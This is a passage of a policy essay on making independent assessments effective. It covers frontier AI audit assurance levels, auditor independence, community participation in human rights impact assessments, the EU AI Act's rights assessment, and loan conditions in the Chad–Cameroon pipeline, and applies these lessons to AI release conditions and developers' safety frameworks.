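An "independent audit" could mean a weekend spent testing a chatbot or a year spent examining the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

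Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. That would presumably mean proving that the examined model is the one the company uses and that the company has no undisclosed system.

OpenAI's agreements give assessors access to training records and internal models, which is more than outside testers usually had in January. But each assessor sees only the part of the company that OpenAI chooses, so even together they probably lack the company-wide view that level 2 of the scale requires.

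The levels would make audits easier to compare and discourage companies from presenting a light review as a deep one. But they mainly describe how much an auditor could see, and access alone does not make an auditor honest. The auditors in Gujarat could take samples directly from the outlet pipe, yet 29% of audits under the old rules still contained a false reading.

Brundage and colleagues therefore treat independence as a separate requirement. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

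The paper has more than forty authors, including staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, so the audit organisations helped write the rules proposed for them. Competent authors without such a connection would be hard to find in a field this small. To the organisations' credit, the rules would also restrict them, because a waiting period makes it harder for their employees to take well-paid jobs at developers.

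The same paper suggests that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. A company could then no longer cite last spring's audit of a model it has since retrained.

### Do only insiders have the skill?

Developers can argue that all this is too much to ask of outsiders. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them work for the developers, which also have the computers needed. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. It decided that few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment and expertise to repeat this work, so it asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead.

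The division of labour was sensible. OpenAI changed the final training process on the reviewers' advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident also supports the developers' argument, because the outside team was too small for the amount of material.

But outsiders lack access because developers refuse it, and a company cannot cite its own refusal as evidence that outsiders are unable to do the work. METR's employee found new weaknesses at Anthropic within three weeks of gaining access. Charnock and colleagues also point out that on-site access can be safer for the developer than remote access, because the company can supervise the evaluators and limit what leaves the building.

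The shortage of skilled assessors limits only who can be a candidate, and the developer need not be the one who chooses among them. In Gujarat, auditors had the same training and equipment under both sets of rules, but they reported more honestly when the plant had no say in hiring or paying them. Insiders also have blind spots, because the people who built a safeguard are seldom the first to imagine how it could fail.

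A workable system for AI could therefore keep the specialists and change who commissions them. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control would assign evaluators from an approved list and set the fee. For now, only one or two organisations can test for some risks, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so the body would have to match evaluators to subjects; assigning them purely at random would waste expertise. It could still choose at random where several evaluators were qualified. It could also send a second team, unannounced, to repeat a sample of the tests.

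The fund would also have to pay enough for a proper assessment. In Gujarat, a proper audit cost far more than the going rate, and plants that paid the going rate got inadequate audits. An AI developer can afford the difference more easily than a textile mill.

Organisations that only use AI can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The welfare office could ask a public auditor or an ombudsman to pick the consultant. It could also pay the whole fee even if it dislikes the report, and promise in the contract not to block publication. These steps require no new research or institution, and the office would give up little beyond some control over the wording.

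## Involving the people affected

An assessor who is independent of the welfare office can still miss a harm that any claimant would spot at once, such as a form that can't be filled in on an old phone. Christopher found that mining assessors explained harms more fully when they spoke to rights-holders directly. But organisations use "involvement" to mean anything from a poster in the waiting room to a vote on whether the project goes ahead, so it helps to ask what people can change by taking part.

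| Form of participation | What people can change | What someone else still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Their own plans | Everything about the project |
| Being consulted | The facts in the report | Which questions to ask, and what to do with the answers |
| Helping to set the scope and choose the assessor | The questions, and who asks them | What to do about the findings |
| Running the assessment | The findings and recommendations | Whether to follow the recommendations |
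| Consenting or refusing | Whether the project goes ahead, and on what terms | Anything outside the agreement |

Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should hold "meaningful consultation" with the people they may harm, which is well short of sharing control with them. Most company HRIAs involve communities and workers only through standard consultation, according to *A Collaborative Approach to Human Rights Impact Assessments* (Cordes, Szoke-Burke et al., 2017).

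Running an assessment does not always give people more influence over the project. Tobacco workers in North Carolina ran an entire assessment but could not oblige any manufacturer to act on it. Residents of Esquel, Argentina, had more influence over a proposed gold mine, which they stopped without running an assessment. Oxfam America's *Community Voice in Human Rights Impact Assessments* describes how Meridian Gold bought the land in 2002 and ignored residents' questions about health risks. Residents rejected the mine in a referendum the next year. Meridian then promised to wait for the community's consent, which it never received. The World Resources Institute estimated the lost profits at US$1.81 billion, assuming the mine would have run as planned.

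### Consent and the Squamish Nation

Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent over projects that affect their lands. "Free" means nobody has bribed, threatened or manipulated them. "Prior" means the consent comes before the work starts, and "informed" means they have had the facts early enough and in a form they can use. The right belongs to the people as a whole, who exercise it through their own institutions, so a company cannot satisfy it by collecting signatures from individual households.

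Oxfam America defines free, prior and informed consent as the opportunity to approve or reject a project before any activity begins, but acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. The disagreement is mostly about the power to reject a project. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states are to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments read as a duty to try to obtain it. That same year, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, ruling that a state must obtain consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. The IFC did not require consent when it lent to the Marlin mine. Since 2012 its standards have required consent in some circumstances, such as moving people off traditional land. However, the IFC accepts that a people can consent even if some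 of its members disagree.

The Squamish Nation, an Indigenous people in British Columbia, has made consent part of an assessment. Woodfibre LNG wanted to build a plant for exporting liquefied natural gas on the site of a former Squamish village. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Woodfibre LNG Project* records that the company agreed to a separate review run by the Nation. The Nation had good reason to want one, because the provincial assessment had not examined the plant's effects on Squamish rights and title to the land, as its representative pointed out in LNG Industry's *Squamish Nation demands greater say in Woodfibre LNG project* (2015).

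The Nation gave its approval in October 2015, with 25 legally binding conditions. Some accounts give the number as 13, but that counts only the conditions that apply to the company. The First Nations Natural Gas Alliance's *How Squamish Nation supports Woodfibre LNG* explains that the others apply to the owner of the gas pipeline and the provincial government.

One condition let the Squamish Nation choose how to cool the Woodfibre LNG plant. The company preferred seawater. The Nation carried out an independent review of that method and two alternatives, and in 2016 its chiefs and council voted for air cooling (Mining and Energy, *Squamish Nation announces decision on Woodfibre LNG plant cooling technology*, 2016). Because of that vote, the company had to change the plant's design and apply to the province for an amended certificate. The federal government amended its own decision in March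 2018.

Woodfibre LNG (2026) now argues that projects proceed with "greater clarity and fewer surprises" when indigenous nations help make the decisions. The company got its plant, so it has reason to say this, but the cooling system is good evidence that the Nation had real power. Few communities start from such a strong position. The Squamish have their own government, and Canadian law requires the authorities to consult them and accommodate their rights. Even so, a vote by the council cannot show that every Squamish family wanted a gas plant.

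### Sharing control with the company

Cordes and colleagues propose a model for communities that want more than consultation but have no recognised power to refuse. In their collaborative HRIA, the affected people and the company design and conduct one assessment together. It has three parts:

- A steering committee, with representatives of the affected people and the company and an independent facilitator, sets the rules and chooses the assessment team. The affected people may want more seats than the company, to make up for its experience of committees.
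- A trustee holds the money and pays it out once the committee has approved a budget.
- A joint team does the fieldwork with at least one independent practitioner. Company members normally stay out of interviews with affected people, and everyone on the team can read confidential company documents in a secure room.

They would prefer a foundation or another outsider to pay for everything. If that is impossible, the outsider should at least pay for the first phase, in which the team decides what to examine, and the company can pay for the rest. This compromise is sensible because a funder has the most influence while the questions are still open. Villagers who give up weeks of work should receive wages, but not so high that they would do anything to keep the job.

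No one had carried out a collaborative HRIA by 2017, and Cordes, Szoke-Burke and Bansal (2019), in *Collaborative and participatory approaches to HRIA*, still knew of none. There is therefore no full case to judge the cost or the results by. Parts of the model have worked elsewhere. At the Tintaya mine in Peru, the community, NGOs and the company each nominated three candidates to lead talks about local grievances, and the one person on all three lists got the job. The travel company Kuoni had an advisory group of outsiders for its assessment in India. The Marlin assessment had a steering committee, but the communities had no seat on it.

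Understandably, nobody has tried the whole model. It requires the company to give up control and the community to work closely with a firm that it may want to see leave. Cordes and her co-authors say their approach may be unsuitable where opposition to a project is uncompromising, and they expect it to cost more than an ordinary HRIA in some cases. Oxfam America asks whether communities in such an arrangement could stop a project. If they could not, opponents would have much the same reason to stay away as they had at Marlin.

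The welfare office has an easier task, because claimants are more likely to want the benefits system to work than to want the office closed. Three claimants, two managers and a facilitator from the ombudsman could choose the assessor and agree on the questions in a few meetings.

### When the community runs the assessment

The best-known method for community-led assessments is *Getting It Right*, a guide that the Canadian organisation Rights & Democracy began developing in 2004 and Oxfam later promoted. The community decides which rights to examine, interviews the people involved, including company staff if they agree, and writes the report. A community can in principle do this without outside help, but by 2015 Oxfam America knew of none that had managed without a support organisation.

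The Farm Labor Organizing Committee, a farmworkers' union, used this approach with Oxfam in North Carolina's tobacco fields in 2010 and 2011. Its researchers talked to hundreds of workers and formally interviewed 103 in five counties. They also contacted ten of the world's largest tobacco companies, but only Philip Morris International and Philip Morris USA gave an interview.

They found widespread violations of human rights and of state and federal law, including unfair wages, unsafe work, bad housing and obstacles to organising. Both Philip Morris companies had standards for how growers should treat their workers, but neither had involved farmworkers in writing the standards or in checking whether growers kept them. A company's own assessor can easily miss this sort of gap, since the policy exists and seems sound as written.

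After the report came out, 14,000 people called on the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to meet the workers, and in 2012 it held its first face-to-face meeting with the union. Oxfam America says the report played a crucial role in this, but it was one meeting, and the public campaign may have mattered more than the findings. The dispute continued, and in 2016 the union joined a complaint to the UK NCP (the British counterpart of the Canadian complaints office) about British American Tobacco, which then owned part of Reynolds's parent company.

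Oxfam's two pilots were hard cases. According to *Human rights impact assessment in practice* (Watson, Tamir and Kemp, 2013), they took place where companies and government agencies had already failed to respond to repeated complaints. A community dealing with a more receptive company might achieve more. But people who run an assessment without the company's agreement still have no power over what it does next. Oxfam America expects companies to adopt fewer recommendations from community-led assessments than from assessments they run themselves.

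Hardly anyone publishes what such work costs. A sample budget in Cordes and colleagues lists wages, travel, interpreters, legal review and printing but gives no amounts. The time involved is better documented. A coalition in the Philippines took ten months to assess a Canadian company's mine on Mindanao, holding 97 individual interviews and eight focus groups in the community. The affected Subanon people later used the report in a complaint to a UN committee.

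Community-led assessment has begun to spread to technology. ARTICLE 19's *HRIA/HRDD Methodology Review* (2023) compares existing methods in preparation for a tool that communities could use to carry out their own assessments of technology companies. Communities will find this harder than assessing a mine because they cannot directly observe or photograph an algorithm.

### How participation fails

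Many communities get involved too late. González (2014), in *Evaluating the Human Rights Impact of Investment Projects*, observes that they usually turn to courts, protests and lobbying when a project is already under way. Assessors can also rush. Kuoni's team spent nine days in Kenya, which Oxfam America considers inadequate. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) allows at most five working days of fieldwork, but this is defensible for a first screening because severe risks then lead to a full HRIA. By contrast, the coordinator of an assessment in the Philippines had been visiting the community for at least two years before the research began, often just to listen.

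Language causes problems that a translator alone may not solve. Oxfam America and Rights & Democracy's *Community-based human rights impact assessments* describes a workshop on "derechos humanos", Spanish for human rights, that a Bolivian team held with members of a Guaraní community. The participants explained that "humano" meant "death" in their language, so they thought the workshop was about the rights of dead people. Claimants may be just as puzzled by a question about their right to social security, though they can easily say what they would do if their money came three weeks late.

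Assessors often hear from leaders instead of the people worst affected, because leaders are easy to find and used to meetings. In two Brazilian communities near steel and mining operations, researchers visited nearly every affected household and recruited local women to help them reach other women. This takes longer, but a male village leader may not know how guards treat women who walk past them, or may choose not to mention it.

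Taking part can also be dangerous. The North Carolina workers were afraid even to ask for clean water, according to Labor Notes' *Fear is Biggest Obstacle, Says Farmworkers Union*, and the authorities deported an undocumented farmworker leader around the time the report came out. Whether or not the two events were connected, other workers could conclude that taking part was risky. Assessors can put participants at risk even when they mean well. Kuoni's assessors held focus groups with child sex workers, which Oxfam America criticised as irresponsible at worst, even with a social worker in the room.

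When a welfare office hires a consultant to assess an AI system, a claimant who tells him how she really supports herself could lose her benefits. He should ask claimants about this only if his contract lets him promise to keep their names and his notes from the office.

### What to conclude from a refusal

People refuse to take part for different reasons, and the assessor should try to find out which applies, if necessary through someone they trust. A person who is afraid may talk to an interviewer from another town. Someone who cannot afford a day off may come if the assessor pays for it. Distrust of whoever commissioned the study is harder to overcome. Cordes and colleagues cite indigenous representatives who do not want companies to hire outside consultants for impact assessments at all, because the results have so often been flawed. People who oppose the project itself may see any assessment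 as a step towards approval, and better practical arrangements will not change their minds.

When people refuse to take part, the remaining participants are probably unrepresentative, as they were at Marlin when most people in Sipacapa stayed away. A refusal does not show how harmful the project is, since a village may stay away because a rival family organised the meeting.

When people decline to take part, the assessor should publish who declined, what they were offered and, if they agree, their reasons. The assessor can use any evidence they have given elsewhere, in a petition, a court case or a referendum. Any finding that depends on their participation should stay open, and the company should not take irreversible steps that rely on it. Where a people has the right to consent, its refusal to take part means that the company does not have consent, however good the rest of the study is.

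Sometimes it is best to drop the assessment. Oxfam America and Rights & Democracy advise teams to reconsider going ahead when the community does not want an assessment, when it would put people in greater danger, or when a campaign against the project would protect them better.

### People affected by a single-purpose AI system

An assessor can draw up a fairly complete list of the people affected by a system that does one job. For the welfare office's screening system, the list would include claimants, their children, and the caseworkers who have to explain the system's decisions. It should also include people who never apply because they are afraid of being investigated. They are missing from the office's records, so the assessor would have to look for them at food banks and advice centres.

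The 300 claimants hiding from violent partners have the most at stake, and they are also the people an invitation could most easily expose. Staff at a women's shelter could speak for them at first and pass on an offer of a private interview. Representatives are a reasonable substitute when contacting people directly would create the risk being studied.

In November 2024, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts. The team first studies the system and its setting, and asks whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. The second part covers engagement with stakeholders. The team then assesses the risks by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and finally plans how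 to reduce them and give people access to remedy. It repeats the work as the system changes.

HUDERIA is voluntary guidance that recommends engagement where appropriate, to learn about the people who might suffer harm and to check the team's ideas about harms and safeguards. This is consultation, so the organisation still makes the decision. While the method was being prepared, ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021) presented a paper written with the research institute Data & Society that called for assessments centred on and driven by communities. The paper warned that assessments could otherwise become a performance, or "human rights washing". The final method gives communities a smaller role than the paper called for. Still, an office that followed the method properly would have to discuss whether it needed AI at all, and claimants could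 contribute a good deal to that discussion.

There are few documented cases in which affected people changed the result of an AI assessment. In Amsterdam, they objected to a system that was later dropped, but their objections don't seem to have been the deciding factor. The system, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed the plan. The city tested the system on real applications anyway, and abandoned it in 2023 after the pilot showed new biases and performed no better than caseworkers.

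Participation had a clearer effect on the design of an algorithm that matches donated food with charities. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, charities and the service's staff each build a simple model of how they would share out the food. The algorithm then counted each model as a vote on every donation. This made the distribution fairer and revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. The project shows that people without technical training can shape an algorithm if given a suitable way to do it. Even here, though, the people who eat the food took part only through the charities.

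### The clause that Parliament lost

For a while, European law looked likely to make some participation compulsory. Neither the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the position that member states' governments adopted in 2022 included a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). ECNL and other groups campaigned for one. In June 2023 the European Parliament added it, along with a duty to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected "to the best extent possible". Organisations using high-risk systems would have had to notify these representatives and bodies such as equality and consumer protection agencies, and give them six weeks to respond. Smaller companies would have been exempt.

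Parliament then had to agree on a text with the governments, and the negotiations narrowed the FRIA and removed the duty to involve people. Article 27 of the final law requires an organisation to describe the categories of people the system may affect, which it can do without meeting any of them. Only recital 96, part of the law's explanatory introduction, suggests that organisations "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. A recital helps courts to interpret the law but doesn't create a duty.

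Parliament's version was fairly weak. An organisation could have argued about what was possible, most of the bodies named in the text were agencies that represent others, and no one had to follow their advice. But the six-week period would have given outsiders a deadline for objecting, and a court or regulator could have asked whether the organisation had contacted them. The final text allows a welfare office to complete its FRIA without speaking to any claimants.

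### People affected by a general-purpose model

Cordes and her co-authors doubt that their collaborative model could work for a whole industry in one country, because too many people would need representation. A general-purpose AI model poses the same problem worldwide. Its developer can identify particular groups who face particular harms, but not "the affected community" as a whole.

Of the people an AI model affects, those who prepare its training data are the easiest to identify, because somebody pays them. In January 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. An assessor can interview these workers much as they would interview miners, away from their managers and with a promise that nobody will lose a contract for talking. The interviews could lead to changes in the workers' pay, the counselling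 they receive and how much disturbing material they see in a day, before the model exists.

People who never use the model are much easier to overlook than its users. A survey of users will not reach a schoolgirl whose classmates use AI to make fake nude pictures of her, or a family living next to the gas turbines that power a data centre. Developers can choose a few such groups by the severity of the harm and give them a specific problem to work on. For example, people who have escaped an abusive partner could show testers how an abuser might use the model to find someone, and then judge whether the safeguards would have stopped him. A developer could also ask an indigenous people for consent before training on recordings of their speech.

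Some choices about a general-purpose model concern everybody, and for those it makes more sense to consult a sample of the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own rules and did about as well in language and mathematics. The participants influenced how the experimental model behaved but had no say in whether Anthropic released anything. Nobody outside the United States took part, although people in most countries use the company's models or are affected by them.

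### Can the public add anything to tests of dangerous capabilities?

Many engineers would accept all this for welfare systems and chatbots but not for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A farmer or a nurse cannot tell whether the model's instructions would work, and giving the details to a public meeting would be reckless. The engineers are right about the measurement. A developer with only a few weeks for testing should spend them on better tests, with virologists to judge the answers.

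But the developer can't decide what to do from the measurement alone. Suppose the virologists conclude that a model slightly raises the chance of an epidemic and will also speed up the search for new medicines. Deciding whether to accept that trade-off means deciding how much danger some people may impose on others. Neither expertise in virology nor ownership of the model gives anyone special authority to make that decision.

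Testers also need facts they do not have. The harm a model could do by hacking hospitals depends on how long a ward can work without its computers, which night staff know better than any security researcher. An engineer at a small waterworks can say whether anyone there would install an urgent software fix within a week. These people do not have to see the tests, because their answers belong in the estimate of severity, which the developer can prepare months before the tests.

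The public should have a say when a developer or government sets the thresholds, before there is a finished model and a release date to protect. When everyone is a potential victim, an elected government has a better claim to speak for them than a charity or a panel picked by the developer. Governments can be slow or badly informed, and a panel of randomly chosen citizens could advise them. Its members would depend heavily on their briefing, so someone other than the developer would have to write it.

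## Attaching conditions to a loan or a release

A threshold for dangerous capabilities protects people only if someone is required to act when a model crosses it. Development banks have long created such duties by writing an assessment's findings into the loan contract. If the borrower breaks the contract, the bank can stop payments.

### From assessment to contract

The World Bank (2025) divides the life of a loan into preparation, appraisal and approval, implementation, and completion. On the way, a risk to people or the environment typically goes through seven steps:

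1. Bank staff give the project a risk category, which determines how much study and supervision it will get. The World Bank has four categories, from low to high.
2. During appraisal, the bank's specialists review the borrower's assessment, visit the site, and judge whether the borrower is able to do what it promises.
3. The bank and the borrower negotiate an action plan, which lists what the borrower will do about each risk and by when.
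4. The bank's board approves or rejects the loan. This is the last point at which the bank can simply refuse.
5. Lawyers make the action plan part of the loan contract. The contract also says what the bank may do about a breach, such as suspending payments, cancelling the unpaid part of the loan or demanding early repayment.
6. The bank pays in stages as the work proceeds. A payment can depend on a particular action, for example finishing new houses before families have to leave the old ones.
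7. Bank staff supervise the project. They read the borrower's reports, visit the site and decide whether to use the powers in the contract.

A recommendation can go through all seven steps and still bind no one if it is vague, like the advice to "engage" or "train" in many mining HRIAs. Even a precise recommendation can fail if its deadline is too late.

### Why the bank's hold weakens

Suppose a bank lends a company US$100 million for a mine in five equal payments, and the contract requires the company to build houses worth US$30 million for the families it will move. Before the first payment, the company has only a licence and some drawings. If the bank pulls out, other lenders may follow and the mine won't be built, so the company will agree to almost any reasonable condition.

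After the fourth payment, the bank can withhold only US$20 million. The mine is nearly finished by then, so another lender might supply the money at an interest rate two percentage points higher, which would cost the company US$400,000 a year, or US$4 million over ten years. Even if the bank also demands the other US$80 million back, and the company has to replace the whole loan on the same terms, the extra interest comes to at most US$20 million over ten years, so breaking the contract still costs the company less than building the houses.

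Real borrowers may also comply because they want another loan, or because a default on one loan can trigger defaults on others. But a bank that relies on these reasons depends on the borrower continuing to need it. It is safer to require the most expensive and least reversible protections before the bank makes the early payments.

### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

In 2000 Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world. Oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to develop three oil fields in the south and pump the oil through Cameroon to the coast. The fullest account of what followed is *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the Independent Evaluation Group. Its evaluators work for the World Bank but report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they judge.

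The World Bank Group provided only about US$338 million, or 9%, of the project's estimated US$3.7 billion cost. Some of that was not its own money, because half of the US$200 million that the IFC (2001) lent to the oil companies was for the account of commercial banks. But the companies and their banks had said they would go ahead only if a multilateral development agency was a partner, so the Bank could ask for far more than its share of the money would suggest.

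The Bank used this position to control how Chad would spend the oil money. A 1999 law divided up Chad's future royalties and dividends. Of every US$100 in royalties, US$10 went into a Future Generations Fund, US$72 to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, US$4.50 to the oil-producing region and the remaining US$13.50 to the general budget. The oil companies had to pay the money into an account in London, from which the Bank's loan would be repaid first.

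Several bodies oversaw the arrangement. Spending proposals needed approval from the Collège, a committee in Chad with five official members and four from civil society, but it could not enforce its decisions. An outside group monitored environmental and social protection for the IFC, and a panel chaired by a former prime minister of Senegal advised the Bank and both governments.

The Bank's board approved the project in June 2000. By August, Chad had spent a large part of a US$25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The government replied, correctly, that the agreement did not cover the bonus. The Bank had written rules for royalties and dividends but had overlooked bonuses, which oil companies also pay to governments.

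Oil money began to arrive in late 2003, earlier than planned, and the oil price then rose steeply. Through 2005 the government pressed the Bank to loosen the law. Parliament changed it anyway on 29 December, according to GlobalMarkets' *World Bank suspends Chad loans*. The new version abolished the Future Generations Fund, released the US$36 million in it, and added security to the priority sectors.

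The Bank reacted quickly, announcing on 6 January 2006 that it would withhold new loans and grants. Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) confirms the date. The Bank also suspended payments on all its projects in Chad and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account. Many of the activists who had opposed the project from the start supported the suspension.

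The freeze was weaker than it looked. One person told the evaluators that the "revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". Chad asked the oil companies to stop paying into the London account, and they did so for a time, after the Bank and the European Investment Bank granted the waiver they had requested.

In a new agreement signed in July 2006, the Bank accepted the end of the fund, and Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security. The evaluators could not find out where the 70% figure came from. Chad spent only about 58% on these sectors in 2007, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

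The Bank then decided to leave Chad's oil sector. It asked informally in March 2008 whether Chad would repay its loans early, and asked more directly in August. Chad agreed during talks in the week of 25 August, according to a statement reproduced by Climate Diplomacy, and had paid by 5 September. Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008) put the repayment at US$65.7 million and Chad's expected oil revenue that year at about US$1.4 billion. Chad therefore needed less than three weeks' expected oil revenue to end the Bank's role in the sector. The IFC stayed on to monitor environmental and social issues.

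### What the conditions achieved

The evaluators interviewed about 100 people, studied the files and visited both countries in February 2009. They rated the programme's outcome unsatisfactory. Chad's annual government revenue had grown from about US$112 million in 2000 to over US$2 billion in 2008, but corruption and the rule of law had worsened and more children were dying. The evaluators still thought environmental protection and spending on the priority sectors were better than they would have been without the Bank. They were almost certain that, with oil prices rising, the companies would have built the pipeline anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

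The evaluators blamed the government above all, and concluded that no other design could have succeeded without the government's commitment. This conclusion is convenient for the Bank, but the evaluators also rated the Bank's performance on the revenue project unsatisfactory and found that it had failed even to monitor poverty properly.

The timing of the conditions also helps explain the result. The environmental conditions applied mostly before and during construction, when the companies still needed their lenders, and the evaluators were satisfied with the companies' compliance. Problems for local people emerged after the pipeline was finished and the companies expanded into new fields. The conditions on oil revenue only started to matter once the oil was flowing, and the government broke them within about two years. This pattern is what one would expect if borrowers keep promises for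 as long as they need the lender, though the comparison is imperfect because a government facing armed rebels differs from an oil company in many ways.

The evaluators also found the revenue rules too detailed and too rigid for a country in such turmoil. They would have preferred softer targets, each with a band around it, so that a small miss led to a review and larger misses led to progressively stronger corrections. Instead, the Bank had to choose between tolerating a breach and suspending everything, a decision a lender will put off for as long as it can.

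### What the World Bank knows about its safeguards

Chad was an extreme case, so it would help to know how conditions work in ordinary loans. The Bank replaced its older safeguards with ten new standards, which apply to projects begun since October 2018. Under the older safeguards, the Bank gave much of its attention to the period before approval. Under the new framework, staff are expected to keep adjusting their supervision as a project's risks change.

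The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) is the plan for an evaluation of the new standards. The evaluation covers 1,546 projects, of which 593 had been running for more than three years by July 2024. The evaluators planned to combine project records with a staff survey, interviews and workshops. They would ask whether the Bank had applied its principles, strengthened borrowers' own systems and improved results for people. The group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* scheduled this evaluation, and a parallel one of the IFC's standards, for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. The IFC is revising its standards and will put a draft out for public consultation.

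The 2024 plan contains no results, but it describes what the Bank had done since the group's previous evaluation of its safeguards, in 2010. The Bank had widened its standards to cover labour and safety, set up a central office for grievances and trained its staff. It had made less progress on taking environmental and social results into account when it judges a project, and its monitoring and reporting still needed work. The Bank had built a database of each project's risks and compliance, but the evaluators could not use the data as they were and had to build their own first.

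Six years after the new standards took effect, the Bank could probably list its borrowers' promises more easily than it could show whether those promises had protected anyone. An opinion article on Common Dreams makes a similar complaint about the IFC. The writers, who are critics of this kind of lending, reviewed 38 livestock projects and found no evidence of what had happened to the action plans after approval. The companies may still have acted without any public record of it.

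Close inspection is also becoming rarer. The evaluation group checks every report the World Bank writes on its own completed projects, but the number of deeper project evaluations, like the one in Chad and Cameroon, fell from 33 in fiscal 2022 to six in 2025. The group has since discontinued them and is replacing them with studies of small clusters of similar projects, which still include fieldwork.

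### How to write a condition

Suppose a mining company plans to move 90 families from six villages, and an assessor recommends that it "improve engagement" with those villages. Suppose also that outside testers get an AI model to write working attack code in 12 of 200 attempts, and recommend "stronger safeguards". Neither recommendation can be enforced as written. The table rewrites each as a condition, using invented details.

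| Part of the condition | Mine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Hold two meetings in each village, in the local language, and answer every objection in writing | Change the safeguards until outside testers can no longer get working attack code |
| Owner | The mine's general manager | The executive who sets the release date |
| Deadline | 60 days before the second loan payment | Before access grows beyond 500 vetted customers |
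| Proof | A monitor hired by the bank interviews 60 villagers picked at random; at least 50 know the date of the move, the compensation and how to object | The testers make 300 new attempts, none of which succeeds, and report to the board |
| Consequence | The bank keeps the second payment, and no family has to move | Access stays at 500 customers; after 90 days the developer switches off the model's coding tools |

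The owner of a condition should be someone who can delay the project. A safety engineer may know best how to fix the safeguards, but can't hold back a launch that their superiors have announced. Someone else should provide the proof that the condition has been met, since the owner will be tempted to conclude that it has.

The consequence should take effect automatically if the proof does not arrive. In Chad, the World Bank had to make a new political decision to suspend its lending. Under the conditions in the table, no such decision is needed, because the payment or the wider release does not happen until the proof arrives. The consequences are also modest at first, which makes people more willing to let them take effect.

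Even a well-written condition covers only part of what the assessor wanted. The monitor can establish that villagers received an answer, but not that the company took their objections seriously. If the families ought to be able to refuse the move, the condition must include that right. Similarly, if all 300 attempts in the AI test fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But real attackers will also try other methods, and even a success rate just under 1% would give someone who tries a thousand times about ten successes. The developer would therefore have to keep monitoring the 500 customers.

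Chad's bonus also shows why definitions matter. If a condition limits access to 500 customers but counts only those who sign up on the developer's website, the developer can comply while a partner company offers the same model to millions.

### What developers have committed themselves to

Safety frameworks are the closest thing frontier developers have to an action plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of them with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and reasons for each score.

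Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with practices already in use. This was most true of governance (who decides and who checks), where the best practices combined would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%.

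The frameworks were weakest on the points a loan contract would treat as essential. In its framework, a company should state how much risk it will accept and commit to pausing if it cannot bring the risk below that level. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and many relied on words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most qualified their commitments to pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

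The percentages should be read with some care, because scoring involves judgement and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had also helped to write the benchmark. They checked only whether a commitment existed on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a score of 34% does not measure how safe a framework is.

The frameworks have also changed since. Anthropic's firm promise to delay a model now covers only one narrow case, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The Astra pause shows that a company can act on a threshold even when its framework as a whole scores badly. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies were correcting a mistake or backing out of a commitment. A developer can change its framework by publishing a new version,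 whereas a borrower has to ask the bank before changing its action plan.

Rigid numbers failed in Chad, and they could fail for AI too, because developers face surprises and a threshold written in 2024 may test for the wrong thing by 2026. But the evaluators of the pipeline asked for flexible responses with clear objectives, and phrases like "may consider" leave even the objective open. A framework could set a firm number that triggers an automatic hold on wider release, and require the company to address the problem while letting it choose among several remedies.

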